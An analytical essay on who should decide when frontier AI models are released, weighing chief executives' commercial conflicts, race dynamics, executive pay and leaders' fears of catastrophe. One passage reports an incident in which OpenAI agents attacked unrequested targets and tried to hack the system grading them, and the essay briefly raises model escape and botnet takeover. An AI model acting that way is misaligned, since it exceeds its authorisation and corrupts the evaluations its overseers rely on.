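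Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can require sacrifices from several departments and conflict with its short-term need to compete and make money. Somebody has to settle these conflicts, and a safety officer normally has no authority over the sales department.

Much of this argument, however, describes a conflict of interest. The person weighing the danger to the public is also responsible for revenue, and may own a large stake in the company. A chief executive who knows what a delay would cost can explain this to the board. That knowledge is a good reason for the board to consult the chief executive before the decision, but it doesn't follow that the chief executive should make it.

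Choosing who decides also means choosing which mistakes the company is more likely to make. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three forecasters who are equally good at spotting countries that are developing nuclear weapons but who require different amounts of evidence before raising the alarm. The one most afraid of missing a case raises the most false alarms. A chief executive and a safety officer could likewise agree on what a model's tests show and still disagree about releasing it, because one worries more about losing customers and the other about a catastrophe, and knowing more about the business would not settle that disagreement.

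Caputo argues that a president who overrides an independent agency is still supposed to serve the public, whereas in an AI company the public good and the profit motive can diverge. The usual case for a strong executive is therefore weaker in a company whose products could harm people outside it.

A company could judge a model's danger separately from its business value. The company's revenue should not affect the judgment of whether the remaining risk to the public is tolerable. If the model is tolerably safe, the chief executive is the obvious person to decide whether it is worth selling, because that is an ordinary commercial decision.

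Nobody can decide what risk is tolerable without considering the benefits. A model that could help cure a disease might justify a risk that a trivial product would not. But benefits to patients are different from benefits to the company, and people without a financial stake can weigh benefits too. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that more independent central banks are better at managing the trade-off between unemployment and inflation, so independence need not mean pursuing a single goal. But they also warn that experts who answer only to each other can stop responding to anyone else's legitimate needs.

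### Control of money and staff

Delaying a model until its safeguards improve achieves little if nobody does the work. Engineers have to build better classifiers, testers need computing power, and managers have to move people from other projects. The chief executive controls all of this, and has more reason to fund their own decision than one forced on them. OpenAI makes the same person responsible for final decisions and for resourcing its safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer checks whether the company's safety policy has enough resources and whether major contracts are consistent with it.

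However, this argument would apply equally well to a chief executive who deliberately understaffed safety teams. It is a reason why other people need the chief executive's cooperation, but no reason to think the chief executive's judgment is better than theirs.

Caputo proposes making safety teams less dependent on that cooperation. The board would ratify appointments to the teams, members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work regardless of the company's growth. The proposal is modeled on the US Federal Reserve, which is funded by interest on government securities and whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms. GovAI has suggested a simpler measure, in which Anthropic would commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

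Safety staff with a separate budget would still need access to unreleased models and help from the people who trained them. Formal powers can also fail against a chief executive with enough support, as when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days.

Still, the chief executive's backing matters more for improving safeguards, which can take many people months, than for declining to release a model, which takes very little work. The resource argument is therefore a good reason to involve the chief executive in planning the improvements, but a weaker reason to let the chief executive approve a release over objections.

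### How the alternatives compare

The table compares the chief executive with three other possible deciders.

| Final decider | Accountability | Speed | Knowledge of the whole company | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | One person, who answers mainly to the board and investors | Hours | Broad, but with a strong commercial interest | Direct |
| Board | Several people, whom shareholders can usually replace | Days, or hours with emergency calls | Broad, but reliant on management for information | Can approve budgets and replace the chief executive |
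| Committee of executives | Shared, unless members' votes are recorded | Hours to days | Combined from several departments | Members run their own departments but usually report to the chief executive |
| Independent safety officer | One person, who answers to whoever can dismiss them | Hours | Narrower | Weak without a protected budget |

A board is a better check on commercial pressure only if it gets reliable information. Caputo points out that OpenAI's board depends on groups whose members the chief executive selects. The board's Safety and Security Committee has a similar problem, since OpenAI arranged for company leadership to brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Letting safety staff speak directly to directors would help and would slow decisions only slightly.

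Committees vary more than the table shows. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) treats a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources as separate design choices, and asks whether its decisions should be binding. If the chief executive can ignore a committee, the chief executive still has final authority. A committee with binding decisions could record each member's vote and reasons, which would address much of the worry about spreading blame among members.

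An independent safety officer might be too cautious. People would blame the officer for a disaster but rarely give them credit for a useful release, so the officer could withhold valuable models for very little gain in safety. Requiring both the officer and the chief executive to approve a release, as Anthropic does, still uses the chief executive's knowledge and need not add much delay. But it does not correct excessive caution, because either person can refuse.

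All of these decision-makers need candid advice, and advisers may hold back if they know what the boss wants. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, describes multiple advocacy, in which people from different parts of an organisation argue the options in a structured debate while the leaders keep their own views private. OpenAI's chief executive could try this by staying silent about a release until the Safety Advisory Group has made its recommendation. Even then, the group's members would know that the chief executive, or a delegate, decides whether to reappoint them each year.

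## Revenue, rivalry and equity as conflicts of interest

When a chief executive delays a model, the company loses sales, rivals get time to catch up, and the chief executive's own shares may fall in value. These effects appear within weeks or months. If the company releases the model and a disaster follows, most of the harm falls on outsiders. Even an honest chief executive can get this decision wrong, because the cost of waiting appears in sales forecasts, while the danger is an estimate that specialists dispute.

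### A simple model of the release decision

Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of waiting for better safeguards, gains the company an amount G. The release causes a disaster with probability p, and the disaster does damage worth H. The company bears only a share s of that damage, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. Its expected loss is p × s × H, so it gains by releasing when

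G > p × s × H.

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from releasing a model, but the release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, of which the company would bear 5%. The company's expected loss is 0.01 × 0.05 × $1 trillion = $0.5 billion, half of its gain, so releasing is profitable on average. The expected loss to society as a whole is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion. The release is worth that risk only if customers and others gain more than $9 billion in addition to the company's $1 billion.

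With these figures, the company does better by waiting only if p exceeds 2%. If it had to bear the whole loss, it would do better by waiting whenever p exceeded 0.1%. Suppose the safety team puts the risk at 1.5% and the sales department puts it at 0.5%. The difference matters a great deal to the public, but the company does better by releasing in either case, so better testing would not remove the conflict.

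The share s probably shrinks as disasters get larger, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. A company worth $1.75 trillion could bear at most 1.75% of a $100 trillion disaster. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. That emphasis is normal for a prospectus, which a company publishes to inform investors before it sells them shares. But shareholders who rely on it will mostly learn about the company's share of the harm.

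### Revenue and spending commitments

Revenue can affect a release decision before the safety tests are finished. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a company whose safety team asks for more testing after the company has promised customers delivery and reserved computing capacity. The sales department wants the release and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's results, so somebody has to approve missing a revenue target if the testing is to continue.

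The leading AI developers have made very large spending commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, $800 billion is about twelve years of revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has ordered, and it needs new models to keep growing. Mowshowitz considered 45% growth in three months disappointing.

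OpenAI has a similar problem, with $665 billion of spending commitments (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, has even more, at $1.08 trillion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). But its revenue was $119.8 billion in the second quarter alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). Its commitments equal a little over two years of revenue at that rate, and much of that revenue comes from advertising, so a late model would probably put less financial strain on Google than on Anthropic or OpenAI.

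Sharma suggests that before approving any launch, a board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the effect on cash and pay. By a rough estimate, Anthropic could afford such a delay. If the delay cost it a quarter of its third-quarter revenue, it would lose $4.2 billion, or about 3% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand. Its chief executive would worry more that customers would move to a rival during the delay and stay there.

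Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he is willing to accept slower growth. In September 2026 he ruled out listing OpenAI's shares that year because of its safety and alignment work (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). He later said that if the company missed its profit targets after listing and the share price fell, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). Postponing the listing is better evidence of this willingness than a promise, since a listing would have raised money. But it doesn't show that he would postpone a model, and OpenAI still has to pay for its computing power.

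These figures show how much pressure chief executives are under. They don't show that any of them released a model because of it.

### Rivals and the marginal risk argument

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rivals' behaviour into their safety rules, which is the clearest evidence that competition can affect a release decision.

The model can also include the marginal risk argument. Suppose a rival has a similar system, and any disaster caused by this company's release would have had a probability r = 0.9 of happening anyway through the rival's. The harm that a chief executive attributes to their own release then falls from $10 billion to $10 billion × (1 − 0.9) = $1 billion.

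This reasoning can persuade even a chief executive who counts everyone's losses, not just the company's. Such an executive would not accept $10 billion of expected harm for a gain of $1 billion if there were no rival. With the rival, the harm and the gain are equal, so any benefit to customers makes release the better choice.

The rival's chief executive can make the same calculation. The expected harm is $10 billion if both companies release, $9 billion if one holds back, and zero if both hold back. A company that holds back alone gives up $1 billion to prevent $1 billion of harm, while the two together would give up $2 billion to prevent $10 billion. Each chief executive is right about the effect of their own choice, so both release, and the expected harm to the public remains $10 billion.

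The calculation also depends on the rival causing the same disaster. That is plausible for some kinds of misuse, because an attacker who can't use one model will use another. It is much less plausible for accidents, because a model escaping one company's controls doesn't take the place of an accident at a rival. If two separate releases each carry a 1% risk of an accident, the combined risk is about 2%, so neither company can subtract the other's risk from its own.

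The value of r is also hard to check. A chief executive who wants to release a model has a motive to believe that rivals are close behind and careless. And r can depend on the decision, since a rival may rush out its own model in response to a launch, or wait if the leading company waits.

Dario Amodei has a different argument for keeping up with rivals. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company raises standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible. In a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that this works far better if the careful company is at the frontier. If he is right, falling behind would harm safety as well as revenue. But then almost any commercially useful release can be defended on safety grounds.

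Calvin had listed actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated concern about safety, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and dropping its commitment to slow down on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He also listed steps that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biology questions, support for regulation and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, though he thought other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Anthropic has at least sometimes accepted a commercial loss, but each chief executive chooses which losses to accept.

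In October, Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. His conclusion did not hold for short delays, but it may still hold for one long enough for Anthropic to lose its lead.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far n competing teams would cut their precautions in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster.

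Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same q, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

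- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth q × e to the team, so it gains ε × q × e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

A team has no reason to change its safety level, q, when the gain from doing so equals the loss. This gives q = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the importance of capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It improves when capability matters more, because cutting precautions then gives less of an advantage.

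The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2, which means the greatest possible advantage in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution. Each figure is the probability of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
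| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More information makes each of these races more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead. AI companies publish test scores for their models and can try each other's products, so the last column is probably closest to their situation. Secrecy isn't an obvious remedy, though, because it can prevent the trust that teams need to agree on limits.

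In the release model, the company takes too much risk because other people bear most of the harm. Teams in the race model cut precautions because they badly want to win, even though a disaster is the worst possible outcome for every team. Making a disaster worse for the decision-maker would still help, since losing the race would then seem less bad by comparison, which would lower e. But with five teams and μ = 2, e would have to fall to 0.4 before they all chose complete safety, even if no team knew any team's capabilities.

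Real companies release many models, learn from each one and can recover from second place, so they should have less incentive to gamble than teams in a single race with one winner. The probabilities in the table are therefore not forecasts. The directions of the effects are more useful, but even these have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

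### What the chief executives own

Amodei owns a small fraction of Anthropic, a very valuable company. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each co-founder holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% to 1.5% of the company before its listing. It puts Amodei's 2025 pay at $654,167 in salary and about $13 million in stock and options. An earlier report, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026), gives a higher total, based on a prospectus seen by Reuters. Amodei's salary rose to $1.4 million in July.

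Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They were sold at $83 each and rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the offer price, Amodei's holding was worth about $19 billion to $20 billion. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), so his holding was worth about $28 billion to $29 billion. At that level, a 1% change in the share price changes the value of his holding by roughly 200 times his annual salary.

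Ordinary shares give a chief executive a personal stake in the company's conflict of interest, but a large holding doesn't automatically make the executive more reckless than the company. Someone who owns 1.4% of the shares gets 1.4% of the company's gain from a release and bears 1.4% of its loss, or $14 million against $7 million in the worked example. Releasing therefore pays for the executive as it does for the company, and the break-even point is the same.

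Altman's case shows that a chief executive can have a conflict of interest without holding equity. He owns no OpenAI shares directly and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment, according to Dina. He now regrets not owning shares and thinks it made people trust him less. Asked whether power motivated him, he said that would be "closer to true", and said he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. Someone with that motive can care about staying ahead even if he earns nothing from it. Chang also reports possible conflicts between OpenAI's business and Altman's extensive personal investments.

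Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has the largest known stake. Chowdhury (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, puts his stake at 48.4% of SpaceX, although Musk says he has not yet earned some of those shares. SpaceX also granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares that depend on its market value and on goals such as a colony on Mars. Gerut estimates these awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if he meets every condition. AI is only part of SpaceX's business, so one model release would usually affect Musk's total wealth less than these figures suggest.

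Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, and his wealth is mostly in its shares. The company has paid him a salary of one dollar for years. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, did not found the company and receives most of his pay in its stock. Both run large advertising businesses, so delaying a model would probably affect their wealth less directly than it would affect the value of a company that sells little except AI.

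Anthropic's listing has made the cost of a delay more visible. Investors now price the company every trading day, and staff can watch the value of their shares change. Outside shareholders still can't outvote the founders on most matters, because the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They influence the company mainly through the share price, which affects how cheaply Anthropic can raise money and how well it can pay its staff.

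In the first test, investors evidently did not treat a six-week training delay as a disaster. Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that the shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, and four days later the shares were well above the offer price. Still, many things move a share price, and this was one short delay by a company in a strong position. A longer delay while a rival was gaining customers would be a harder test.

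### Research on executive pay and product safety

Shareholders gain and lose equally as the share price rises and falls, but holders of stock options do not. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose the share price and the option's fixed price are both $100, and a risky product is equally likely to raise the share price by $40 or lower it by $60. Shareholders lose an average of $10 per share. The executive makes $40 per option if the product succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average gain of $20. The executive therefore benefits from a gamble that loses shareholders money on average.

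Boards often want some of this effect. Gilroy (2015), in a university article also titled *Throwing caution to the wind*, explains that directors expect chief executives to be too cautious, because executives can lose their income, reputation and job if a project fails. Options are supposed to correct that excess caution.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, tested whether options also make products less safe. They studied companies with at least $10 million in sales and assets, in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely. They calculated the share of each chief executive's pay that came from options, averaged over two years, then checked whether the company had any product recalls in the following year, and how many.

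Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them. The study measured pay before the recalls, which helps rule out recalls having changed the pay. But pay wasn't assigned at random. A board that wants an aggressive strategy may both grant more options and hire a bolder chief executive, and the strategy or the person could then explain the recalls.

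Wowak and colleagues found that the link was also weaker for founders and for longer-serving chief executives. This matters for AI because Amodei, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg all co-founded the companies they run. Pichai is the main exception.

Options are also a small part of Amodei's wealth. Gerut counts 2,185,400 options that he can exercise now, equal to about 1% of his shares. Options make up more of his recent pay, which is closer to what the study measured. In 2026, Anthropic gave him about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, which turn into ordinary shares over time. Musk's awards resemble options more closely, since he gets nothing from them if he doesn't meet their conditions.

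Product recalls, the outcome in the study, also differ from AI catastrophes. Recalls are common enough to count, and the company that made the product pays for many of them. An AI catastrophe would be rare, might be impossible to trace and could do far more damage than any company could pay for. The study is good evidence that the form of an executive's pay is associated with ordinary product safety, but it gives no way to estimate how much stock options raise the risk of an AI catastrophe.

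### Why a company might still hold back

A high valuation can make a chief executive more careful, because a large company may have more to lose than the worked example suggests. Five per cent of $1 trillion is $50 billion, less than 3% of Anthropic's value of roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. A 1% chance of a disaster that destroyed the company's reputation and wiped out its shareholders would be an expected loss of $17.5 billion. That is far more than the $1 billion gain, so the company should wait.

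This works only if people can connect the disaster to the company. They might not be able to if an attacker used several companies' models, or if no one discovered which model had helped. If the chance of making the connection were 5%, the expected loss would fall to about $0.9 billion and releasing would be profitable again. The gain can also be much larger than $1 billion if a release helps decide which company leads the industry. Concern for reputation is likely to be most effective at preventing visible failures that customers can blame on one developer.

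Legal liability has a similar limit. Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, which raises s directly, but they can't collect more than the company and its insurers have. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without that insurance, a company also misses the warning it would get from an insurer charging more to cover a dangerous release. Liability should therefore do more to prevent harms costing millions or billions of dollars than harms costing trillions.

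Paying executives in shares they must hold for years would stop them from selling before problems appear. Amodei's restricted units vest quarterly over several years, provided he stays at Anthropic. This makes it harder to profit from a careless launch and then leave. But a long-term shareholder still bears only the part of the harm that falls on the company, and gains more than a short-term one from a lasting lead over rivals.

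Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would greatly reduce what they personally gain from a higher share price. But the pledges are not legally binding, and a founder who plans to give the money to good causes may feel more justified in wanting the price to rise.

Some customers will pay for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. These customers have good reasons to want a model that follows instructions and keeps their data secure, but less reason to pay extra for protection against a biological attack, since most of the victims would be people outside their business.

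A customer can also want fewer restrictions. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic kept the restrictions and warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay or decide against buying its products.

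## Whether a chief executive who fears AI catastrophe is a safer decider

A chief executive who thinks AI could kill everyone, including their own family, has a reason to hold back a dangerous model however much the delay hurts the company. The same fear can lead them to build the technology before someone they trust less does. Several of the industry's best-known people say they have this fear, and some of them can approve a release alone or with one colleague.

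### What they have said about the danger

In May 2023, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking developers to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months, and he launched xAI that July.

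*Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 12 September 2026) gives Musk's estimate of the probability of doom as 10% to 20% and Amodei's as 10% to 25%. These are informal guesses with no agreed time limit or definition of doom, so the difference between them means little.

Altman avoids putting a number on the risk of extinction from AI. *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that, when asked about a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, he called even that "unacceptable" and said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. In *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) recalls his more flippant remark from years earlier that AI would most likely end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime.

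*Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Altman fears both that humans could lose control of AI and that one person, company or country could use it to impose a worldview on everyone else. The second fear applies to Altman himself, as OpenAI's chief executive, as much as to anyone.

Hassabis told a summit in Dublin on 14 October that the year's hacks by AI agents were "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought that current systems were too weak to cause major damage, but that bigger attacks could come within a year or two if security didn't catch up.

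Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, plays down the danger. In a post on 15 September, he argued that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so companies already have a strong incentive to align their models. He also cited "significant liability" as a reason for companies to be careful, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares him with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said companies should pause if a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

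Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers notice, but not for harm to people who aren't customers. Still, Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, so a chief executive can hold back a product without fearing extinction.

### How the fear could improve decisions

A chief executive who counts all the harm a disaster would do, not just the harm to the company, would need a much larger benefit before approving a risky release. Fear can also affect how they read the evidence. If a test finds no dangerous ability in a model, a worried executive is more likely to ask whether the testers missed something.

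A chief executive who fears AI catastrophe may also attract staff who share the concern. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the practice, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects that some candidates mention safety practices mainly to seem a good fit.

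The concern is common among staff. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. But a chief executive could employ hundreds of worried people and still hear few objections to particular decisions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which colleagues accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

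Fear may also make a costly delay easier to accept. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem defying investors if he needed to pause or stop development. He also said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is at least consistent with what Amodei had been saying since September.

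### Amodei's case for slowing down

The fullest account of how a worried chief executive thinks comes from two essays that Amodei published in the autumn of 2026. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives two reasons for wanting slower progress. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he thought had drastically sped up the field since about the summer.

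The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models a rich source of evidence, and believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

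In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on other companies and governments, so Amodei was mostly asking for a delay that his rivals would share. He presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

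In the November essay, Amodei went further and set out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, developers would initially wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days. That gap makes sense if Amodei thinks Anthropic can accept a long wait only when rivals wait too, but it also shows how much of his caution depends on them.

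He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. After the third, he pledged in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Taken literally, this is a large commitment, because Anthropic would stop even if authoritarian states kept building AI. But the condition is very hard to meet. Even a 25% estimate of the risk of catastrophe would not trigger the pledge if the chief executive still believed that AI could be built safely. Amodei also didn't say what evidence would change his mind or name anyone outside the company who would judge it.

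Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The AI Futures Project thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. If negotiations failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

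This disagreement matters for final authority because, if Lifland is right, even an honest and frightened chief executive will approve models too early if they believe that a year or two is enough.

### Why fear can be a reason to be first

Suppose a chief executive believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% if their company leads the field and 25% if a rival does. If the company goes ahead with its next model, it has a 60% chance of leading. If it holds back, that chance falls to 30%, but the extra time for safety work lowers the risk by two percentage points whoever leads.

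- Going ahead carries a risk of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 25% = 16%.
- Holding back carries a risk of 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 23% = 18.5%.

So this chief executive goes ahead to prevent a catastrophe. An executive who is twice as afraid makes the same choice, because doubling all the risks and the benefit of waiting raises the totals to 32% for going ahead and 37% for holding back. The choice changes only if the executive thinks their company is less exceptional. With the original benefit of two points, holding back is safer whenever the gap between the company and its rivals is below about 6.7 points.

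Founders who worried about AI and distrusted its existing developers have reasoned this way before, and they started three competing companies. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that AI development almost certainly couldn't be stopped, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first. They founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and others later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, started xAI.

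Amodei acknowledges that staying ahead to lead a "race to the top" also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei "has to take this position" on how far good choices can reduce the risk, because no other position would justify Anthropic's strategy. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, encouraging rivals to copy them does little to make up for encouraging them to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

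People find it harder to check a belief when they have an interest in it, though that doesn't make the belief false. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 8 October 2026) that he used to minimise colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to continue.

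Bengio thinks chief executives have often spoken about the danger of AI but done too little about it. He accepts that shareholders, profits and the race constrain them, but writes that their actions are not those of "leaders who truly believe they have a choice". Each American company claims that only it would deploy the technology morally. Bengio disagrees because he thinks no company is prepared to build AI safely, and he asks staff who prioritise safety to leave. He has a stake in whether they do, because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is developing its own AI and needs researchers.

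Bengio's advice to leave could weaken the checks on a chief executive. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain may object less, and Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Leaving makes more sense if objections inside the company rarely change a decision, and those who leave may keep some influence. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in the summer, joined METR, the kind of outside evaluator that Amodei wants companies to give access to. Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

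### Research on overconfident chief executives

The example above depends on how highly a chief executive rates their own company, a kind of belief economists have studied for two decades. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred it from when executives exercised their stock options. A chief executive's wealth and career already depend heavily on one company, so it is usually prudent to exercise options once the share price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate classed executives who repeatedly kept their options past that point as overconfident. These executives invested more when their companies had plenty of cash, which fits a belief that their projects are excellent and that outside investors undervalue them.

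*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) found that overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition than other chief executives. Investors apparently thought worse of their deals, since their companies' shares fell by an average of 0.9% when they announced one, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives.

The later paper *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), by David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh, also found benefits. Companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share prices, but in innovative industries alone they also obtained more patents, and more citations to them, for a given amount of research spending. A board choosing someone to lead an AI company may therefore favour overconfidence for good commercial reasons.

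None of these studies measured whether an executive feared a catastrophe, and a person can fear a technology while being confident in their own company. The research therefore gives a reason to distrust any chief executive's judgment that their company is much safer than its rivals, but no reason to doubt that Amodei or Altman is sincere about the danger. The evidence is indirect, though, because a bad acquisition costs shareholders money and soon becomes visible, while a company's relative safety may stay uncertain for years.

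Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda studied a possible remedy in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (2015). After American rules in the early 2000s forced many companies to make their boards more independent, overconfident chief executives at those companies cut investment and risk, and their acquisitions performed better. These changes did not occur at companies that had already met the new standards. This suggests that overconfident chief executives do better with independent directors, and that a sincere fear of AI would not replace those directors.

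### Telling whether the belief changes decisions

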